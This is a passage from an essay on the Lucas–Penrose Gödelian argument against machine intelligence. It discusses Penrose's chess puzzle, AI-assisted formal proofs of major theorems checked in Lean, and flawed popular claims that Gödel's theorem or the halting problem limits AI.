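Penrose used chess to illustrate the point. In *Shadows of the Mind* he described a game position in which the computer Deep Thought threw away a draw by capturing a rook, which broke up the wall of pawns protecting it. In March 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published a position based on the same idea. According to Chess.com's *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?*, it was "designed to be unsolvable for computers" but relatively easy for humans.

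White has only a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, so chess programs evaluated the position as easily winning for Black. Friedel (2017) reported in *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness?* that Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead and Houdini 5.01 put Black 24.91 pawns ahead.

White can draw. As Futility Closet (2020) explains, most of Black's pieces are stuck behind pawns, and the bishops can neither free them nor checkmate the white king. All three bishops move on dark squares, and White's pawns stand on light ones. So White only needs to keep the king on light squares and avoid moving the pawns, even to capture a rook. After fifty moves by each side with no capture or pawn move, White can claim a draw.

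James Tagg, the institute's head, said in Futurism's *This puzzle could reveal the key to human consciousness* that a computer would need far more calculations than today's supercomputers can manage. That may be true of a program that tries every sequence of moves, but the blocked position allows a method that needs far less computation. If White follows the plan, only the white king and the three bishops ever move. The king can reach at most 25 light squares, and there are 2,600 ways to place the bishops on the free dark squares, so there are at most 65,000 arrangements. A laptop could check them all in moments and confirm that White is always safe.

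The programs of 2017 misjudged the position because they relied on counting pieces and looking ahead, which works well in ordinary games. Friedel's article called the logic of the experiment "not compelling", which seems fair. The position shows a weakness in one way of programming chess, and a different program can make up for it.

### The results of 2026

Research mathematics is a harder test. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the agents' achievement was to spell it out in 13 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

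On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, most of them about open problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 problems. The model had tried about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but none of those three did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

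On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. An earlier attempt by Claude had failed, though Anthropic reported that it led to a new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. According to Williams (2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

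Alpöge contributed a great deal to the proof. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and argues that current AI could not have done it alone. By Alpöge's own account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore weak evidence about what a machine can do unaided. OpenAI's results are better evidence because they came from a single prompt, which leaves little room for guidance.

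### How a checker makes up for an unreliable model

Language models still make mistakes in proofs, and in a long proof even rare mistakes add up. If a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, the whole proof will be right less than once in 20,000 attempts. But if a checker tests each step as the model writes it, and the model tries again whenever a step fails, the model will need only about 1,010 tries on average, and every step of the finished proof will be valid. In real proofs a model may also follow a route that leads nowhere, but there too, its errors make the proof take longer without making the result less certain.

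The checker does not establish that the theorem is the one people care about. In an example from Xena, someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only one of the paper's corollaries.

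Stating the Riemann hypothesis was easier, because Lean's mathematical library already contained a statement that experts had vetted. Other people compiled Alpöge's code and confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. The checker could still be faulty, and Xena notes that Lean had had a fault that could let invalid proofs through. The Riemann proof was therefore run through several independently written checkers. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. One checker, con-leche, accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

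Con-leche also comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes set theory. Some such assumption is necessary because Lean's logic, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. So trusting the Riemann proof requires trusting some axioms, as it would if a person had written it.

### Gödel's proof inside a machine

People have also put Gödel's own theorems through proof checkers. Natarajan Shankar checked the first theorem in 1986 with the Boyer–Moore theorem prover. Russell O'Connor checked a version of it in the proof assistant Coq in 2003, and Lawrence Paulson checked both theorems in Isabelle, another proof assistant, in 2013. Paulson worked with a theory of finite sets that is about as strong as Peano arithmetic (PA). For the first theorem, he formally proved that if this theory is consistent, there is a true sentence that can be neither proved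 nor disproved in it.

Lucas said that a rational being could follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the Gödel sentence is true. These formal proofs contain that reasoning in full, including the step from consistency to the truth of the sentence, in a form that a computer can check. That step therefore can't be the part that no computation could capture. The proofs don't show that a computer could have discovered the reasoning, because Shankar, O'Connor and Paulson planned them and the software verified the details.

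The result still depends on the theory being consistent. Isabelle's logic is strong enough to prove this consistency, so it can establish the Gödel sentence without assuming it, just as a mathematician who has reasons to trust Peano arithmetic can. Isabelle's logic can't do the same for its own Gödel sentence, and nobody has shown that people can do it for theirs.

### What the results say about the Gödelian arguments

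Lucas's crucial premise was that a person can see the truth of the Gödel sentence of any machine supposed to equal them. The new theorems do not affect this premise, because it depends on whether people can know that such a machine is consistent. Koellner had used PA with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom to illustrate how hard it can be to tell whether a system is consistent. That system is now known to be consistent, because the hypothesis is true and adding a truth to PA cannot cause a contradiction. That knowledge came from a proof in number theory that a program can check, not from reflection on Gödel's theorem.

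The results do weaken Penrose's broader view that deep mathematics depends on a kind of understanding that no computation can reproduce. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, write that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". The models learned from texts that mathematicians wrote, but those texts did not contain solutions to the open problems that OpenAI's model solved. Even if the models borrowed human insight from the texts, whatever they extracted and applied to new problems was computable.

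The results also weaken a common reason for doubting that the mind is computational. Feferman, for example, doubted it because mathematicians don't find proofs by mechanical search. Language models don't find proofs that way either, yet they work entirely by computation. This doesn't prove that the mind is computational, because people and models may reach the same theorems in quite different ways, and no list of shared successes can rule out an ability that only people have.

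Penrose and Douglas Hofstadter disagreed about whether machines could think, but both expected self-reference to be central to the answer. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) observes that AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are well defined enough to judge, and that nobody had to build in anything about self-reference. Models learned to talk about themselves in the same training that taught them to talk about everything else. He adds that the famous uses of self-reference in logic were to prove negative results, such as that no program solves the halting problem.

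This is good evidence about what engineers need to build, but it is not an objection to the Gödelian argument. The diagonal construction works on any program, so a model has a sentence like D whether or not its designers thought about self-reference. Aaronson also calls consciousness extremely mysterious and leaves open that Penrose may be right about it. In a 2024 conversation that FQxI posted as *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?* (2026), Penrose was still arguing that consciousness goes beyond computable physics.

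### Proving without understanding

Many mathematicians accept that AI can solve major problems but deny that solving them is the purpose of mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A famous problem was a useful target because anyone who solved it had almost certainly found new ideas, which others could then study, simplify and teach. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts rapidly will break the link between solving problems and finding new ideas.

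The Riemann proof fits this worry, because Alpöge published no paper explaining it. He said that one would run to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further than the medallists and claim that an argument is a proof only if people can share it and gain insight from it. They are proposing to change the word's meaning. Gödel's theorem uses "proof" to mean a list of formulas that a program can check, and Alpöge's library is a proof in that sense.

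Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He pointed out that standards of understanding have changed before, and that the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups was already more than any one mathematician could fully absorb. Interpreting what an AI system produces may take a group of people, but he does not think that is necessarily a defect.

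The medallists are concerned with human understanding, while Penrose asked whether a machine could understand anything. But if they are right that a machine can solve a major problem without giving anyone much insight, then it is possible to prove a theorem without understanding it. This is a difficulty for Penrose, who inferred a claim about understanding from a claim about what mathematicians can prove. His formal argument, like Lucas's, compares minds with machines only by the statements they can establish. Someone who has only checked every line of a proof can establish the same statement as someone who also sees why the theorem is true.

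## Why the argument keeps returning

In 2026, while AI systems were proving famous theorems, magazines and blogs kept publishing new versions of the Gödelian argument. Most repeat steps that critics objected to decades earlier.

### From Turing to language models

The argument is one of the nine objections to thinking machines that Turing tried to refute in his 1950 paper, according to The New Atlantis. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* points to an imaginary conversation in the same paper, in which a machine takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721, so Turing's imaginary machine made mistakes, while later versions of the argument assume an infallible one. Gödel gave his more cautious disjunction in a 1951 lecture.

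Lucas wrote his paper after Turing's, read it to the Oxford Philosophical Society in October 1959 and published it in 1961. Many of the replies were so rude or careless that he thought he "must have touched a raw nerve", though he added that this did not prove him right. Penrose brought the argument to a much larger public with his books of 1989 and 1994. In the mid-1990s he told the journalist Kam Patel that he had not expected the interest in the first book or the vehemence of its critics, especially those who worked on AI.

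Since 2023 the argument's usual target has been language models, or the artificial general intelligence (AGI) that might follow them, a system that matches people at every intellectual task. In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Against Professional Philosophy's *Artificial but not intelligent* used the theory of computable functions to argue against AGI. Articles about the halting problem, Gödel's theorem and hallucination followed in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

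### Every new machine is a new target

Lucas offered a general method for refuting whatever machine the mechanist proposes, so new kinds of computer don't make the argument outdated. Anyone can apply it to them without knowing much about how they work.

In June 2026 the same philosophy site, Against Professional Philosophy, returned to the limits of computation with *Creativistic Philosophy* (2026), an instalment about the halting problem. It begins with the AI agents that now write more and more computer programs, and asks whether programming can be completely automated. The question applies Turing's 1936 theorem to a new occupation. The halting problem would prevent full automation only if programmers had to solve it, and human programmers work without solving it.

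Daniel Dennett, Douglas Hofstadter and Robert Kirk complained that Lucas took too little notice of how sophisticated computers had become. In their view, he confused a machine's basic operations with the input and output that are supposed to represent a mind. Lucas replied that a compiler, which translates a programming language into machine code, is deterministic, so it is fair to describe the machine at either level. That is true of a compiler, because the program and its translation specify the same operations. But a language model's sentences are not a translation of the arithmetic that produces them, so they can be inconsistent even when the arithmetic is correct.

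### A true theorem beside a doubtful sentence

The most difficult part of a popular article about Gödel and AI is the theorem, which is true. The mistake is usually in a sentence of ordinary prose that connects the theorem to machines.

Harper (2026), in *Infinities, impossibilities, and the man in the white linen suit*, explains incompleteness and the halting problem well. He notes that incompleteness is not a claim about consciousness or creativity, and that people routinely use programs that usually predict correctly what other programs will do. But he thinks the theorem matters to the AI boom because it is about systems that follow rules, and he counts all software, including AI, among them. Software does follow rules, but this does not make its output a list of theorems. Weather forecasts, for example, also come from software that follows exact rules, and people don't attribute wrong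 forecasts to incompleteness.

Headlines often leave out what caution there is. The gaming site Mein-MMO's *AI like ChatGPT can program, but it struggles with a simple task* traces a limit of modern AI to a 1931 theorem. *AI’s Ultimate Limit*, a post on the blog merginit, responds to a German video with a similar title, about a simple task that every AI fails. The post objects that such videos present a philosophical dispute as settled fact and use the authority of mathematics "to create a sense of certainty that simply isn't there".

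### From one system to every system

Gödel's theorem implies that for every suitable system, there is a truth that the system does not prove. It is easy to confuse this with the claim that there is a truth that no system proves. The difference is like that between "everyone has a mother" and "there is a woman who is everyone's mother". The second claim about systems is false, because one can add any true sentence of arithmetic to Peano arithmetic (PA) as an axiom.

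Patel summarises Penrose as claiming to show that there are "certain truths that cannot be proven by computation alone" but are obvious from outside the system. However, another formal system may be able to prove what the first cannot. An admirer's essay, *You've Been Penrosed*, moves more plainly from the limits of one system to the limits of all machines when it asserts that "no machine whatsoever can tell you which theorems are true but unprovable". No machine can list all the truths that PA leaves unproved, but a program that works through the theorems of set theory will print some of them, including PA's Gödel sentence.

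Penrose was still using the argument in February 2025, in an interview that circulated online with the claim that Gödel's theorem debunks a myth about AI. According to TubeGraph's summary of a Penrose interview on the video channel mk_thisisit, he thinks that AI systems do not know what they are doing and that "artificial cleverness" would be a better name for what they have. He compared them to mathematics students who are good at repeating what they have learned but do not understand it.

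The comparison with students is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on Gödel. Teachers find out who understands by setting unfamiliar problems, and AI systems have now solved many of those. Penrose's Gödelian claim is different. *You've Been Penrosed* quotes him as saying in an interview, "Conscious understanding allows you to see the rules are true", and he adds that someone who sees this can go beyond the rules. That works for PA, whose axioms are few and simple. The argument fails when he extends it from PA to whatever rules the person might be following, since nobody has shown that a person could recognise those as true, or even write them down.

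The argument keeps coming back even after critics have answered it. *Roger Penrose AI skepticism* (2021) observes that Penrose responded to earlier criticism with more complicated variants, then returned to the most basic version in a recorded talk. According to TubeGraph, the channel mk_thisisit has also featured counter-arguments by the computer scientist Tomasz Czajka.

### From a worst case to a rate

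Readers often take a worst-case result to explain the errors they see every day.

Roden's article *How Gödel and Turing outlined the limits of AI*, published by the German technology site heise in 2026, links the two theorems to chatbots inventing book titles. Citing several recent papers, he writes that hallucinations "are not an implementation error that could be trained out with more data". His account of Gödel's proof is sound in outline, but "every model fails on some question" does not imply "this is why the model got my question wrong". Diagonal proofs like those of Xu and colleagues show that a model fails somewhere among infinitely many questions, which does not explain why it invents a book title. Developers can also reduce hallucination considerably, as Google did between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

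Heise has also published a sceptical article that does not rely on Gödel. In *On the limits of large language models and the unattainability of AGI*, Stal argues from how engineers build and train the models. He objects, for example, that information passes through a transformer in only one direction, which prevents the feedback found in human thought. One can test such a claim and find it outdated or only partly right. A model that writes down intermediate results, for instance, does feed them back into its first layer. A claim that rests on a theorem about all possible programs is harder to test.

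A worst-case estimate can also reflect a very slow method. A Russian-language news article, *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* (roughly, "Mathematical proof that absolutely safe AI is impossible"), gives the travelling salesperson problem as one of two barriers to safe AI. It says that finding the shortest route would take 77 years for 20 cities and 8.4 quadrillion years for 30. These figures are for a computer that tries every ordering of the cities at a billion a second. With 20 cities, it would try each round trip 40 times, once for every starting point and direction. A much faster algorithm from 1962 needs about a trillion steps for 30 cities, which takes about a quarter of an hour at a billion steps a second, given enough memory. The problem does become infeasible for some larger sets of cities, but that is no reason to think that making an AI system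 safe requires solving it.

### A limit for machines but not for people

Many versions of the argument assume that people escape the limit. An opinion piece in the German magazine Physik Journal (2025) argues that they do because learning changes the physical structure of a brain, whereas in a computer it changes only the contents of the registers. The piece concludes that software must obey the laws of mathematics, including Gödel's theorem, and that biological intelligence need not. But the contents of a register are physical too, and a program can simulate a network that grows new connections. The argument depends on whether a program could calculate the changes in a brain, and the fact that those changes are physical does not settle that.

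Mind Matters (2024) argues that people will never build an AI as capable as themselves. It claims that an accurate partial halting detector, a program that correctly tells whether some programs halt, can come only from a more powerful detector, so any detector people build must be weaker than the one in their heads. A counterexample is a program that runs another program for an hour, reports that it halts if it stops in that time, and otherwise abstains. A student could write this detector, and it would settle many cases that the student could not work out in a lifetime.

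The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* (2026) relays, via the news agency RBC-Ukraine, a summary of the French science site Futura's September 2026 coverage of the halting problem. According to this summary, Turing's result refutes the "singularity", the idea that machines which teach themselves will eventually solve every problem. It does refute that idea, but a machine could be far better than people at mathematics, medicine and engineering without solving every problem, and people can't solve every problem either. The summary also concludes that no AI could fully check another one, although Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that works for all programs.

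### The Infinite Choice Barrier

The "Infinite Choice Barrier", which circulated online in 2025, is a more ambitious attempt. It defines AGI as an algorithm that performs all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and claims a formal proof that no such algorithm can exist. Let π be any program that always gives an answer, let x be a problem, and let Φ(x) be the best answer to it. The supposed theorem is that for every ε > 0 there is a problem x with

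Loss(π(x), Φ(x)) ≥ ε,

where the loss measures how far the program's answer is from the best one. In words, every program does badly on some problem.

According to the proof, being within ε of the best answer on every problem is a non-trivial property of programs, so by Rice's theorem no program can decide in general which programs have it. The proof then concludes that no program has it. But a property is non-trivial only if some programs have it and others lack it. If Rice's theorem applies here, then some program is within ε of the best answer on every problem, which contradicts the proof's conclusion.

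A second part of the argument is that a program has a finite stock of symbols, so it cannot form a concept that those symbols do not already contain. On this view, an AI trained only on Newton's physics could never arrive at relative time. But Einstein explained relative time with the ordinary alphabet and standard mathematical notation. New concepts come from new combinations of old symbols, and programs routinely combine symbols.

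Readers found other problems when the argument appeared on discussion sites. One pointed out that the halting problem already shows that every algorithm gets some question wrong, so a much longer proof of the same thing adds little. Another objected to an example in which an AI never finishes analysing a delicate question about a partner's weight, saying that ChatGPT answers such questions. Several asked why the same limit would not apply to people. The reply was that the proof need not explain how people escape the limit, because they have done so in the past, as when Einstein gave up absolute time.

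People have sometimes found new frameworks, but that doesn't show that an algorithm could not have found the same ones, or that people succeed on every problem in the class. The definition required only human-level performance, and the theorem, even if true, would rule out only perfect performance.

### Reasons for wanting the conclusion

People probably also return to the argument, despite its well-known faults, because they like its conclusion. That motive would not make the argument wrong. This is an interpretation, but some of the argument's defenders have described what they hoped for.

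The larger issue for Lucas was free will. At the end of his 1961 paper he wrote that philosophers since Newton had felt forced to choose between science and the belief that people are responsible for what they do, and he thought his argument removed the need to choose. He developed the argument further in *The Freedom of the Will* in 1970. Twenty years later he described mechanism as the view that the mind is a finite system governed by deterministic laws, and wrote that materialism had long seemed to lead to nihilism.

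Even if the argument worked, it would not show that people have free will. A program with a source of random numbers is not deterministic, but it is still a machine. Conversely, a process can be deterministic without being computable, for example one whose nth output is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it does not. No program could reproduce a mind that worked like that, but the mind would still have no choice about what it did next.

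Penrose learned about Gödel's theorem as a postgraduate at Cambridge in the 1950s. He told Patel that it "resonated with a feeling that there was something outside computation". The feeling seems to have come before the detailed argument, which he did not publish until 1989. He denied that he was defending the special status of human beings. Indeed, he thought people might one day build a genuinely intelligent device, perhaps a non-biological one, if they learned to use the physics he was looking for.

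*You've Been Penrosed* admires Penrose's argument for different reasons. It treats human understanding as evidence of a soul, calls Penrose's claim a political statement against powerful technology companies, and laments that Penrose himself is a physicalist, someone who believes that everything is physical. The argument thus appeals both to a physicist looking for new laws and to a believer who thinks no physical law could explain human understanding.

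Turing noticed this kind of attraction in 1950. Another of the nine objections he considered was that thinking machines would be too dreadful to contemplate, and he suggested that people who felt this needed consolation more than refutation. Wishful thinking can also favor machine intelligence, since anyone who has invested a career or a fortune in AI has reasons to dismiss a supposed limit on it.

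### Five questions for a new version

The faults in these cases suggest what to ask when the argument next appears.

1. Which system does the theorem cover?
2. Does the argument show that this system is consistent, or only assume it?
3. May the system decline to answer?
4. How often do the inputs that defeat it occur?
5. Would the same proof apply to a person?

*LLMs will hallucinate forever* (Parra Moyano, 2025), an article for the business school IMD, is a good test because it raises nearly all of these points. It presents the OpenAI paper on why language models hallucinate as confirmation that hallucination is not a bug, then uses Gödel to give a deeper reason. Parra Moyano argues that a model's training data is its "rulebook", that every rulebook has gaps, and that the model invents an answer when a question falls into one, so hallucination is "a Gödelian inevitability".

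The system in this argument is the training data. Gödel's theorem is about axioms together with rules of inference, and a collection of web pages has neither. The article's examples of gaps include a missing financial figure and a court case that does not exist. Somebody who knows the figure can close that gap by adding it to the data, whereas adding a Gödel sentence to a formal system always leaves the new system with another one.

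The article neither shows nor assumes consistency. Parra Moyano writes that the data is inconsistent and contains falsehoods, and he is surely right. But an inconsistent set of axioms has no unprovable truths that could cause hallucinations.

Parra Moyano first writes that an AI lacks the human capacity to say "I do not know". He then reports that OpenAI's newer model declined to answer more than half the time, compared with about 1% for earlier ones, and grants that a system that declines to answer could be consistent but incomplete. If so, hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion in the OpenAI paper, where they hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

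The article does not estimate how often the gaps matter. An estimate could come from OpenAI's own test, but not from Gödel's theorem. In that test, the older model gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the newer one, although any Gödelian limit would apply to both.

The article handles the last question better than most. Parra Moyano describes the theorem as a ceiling on any intelligence, "human or artificial", much as Whiteley's sentence put Lucas in the same position as his machines. But he also recommends human judgement to get outside the rulebook, and a limit that people share gives no reason to prefer their judgement. His advice to question what a model produces is still sensible, because even the newer model got about a quarter of the questions wrong.
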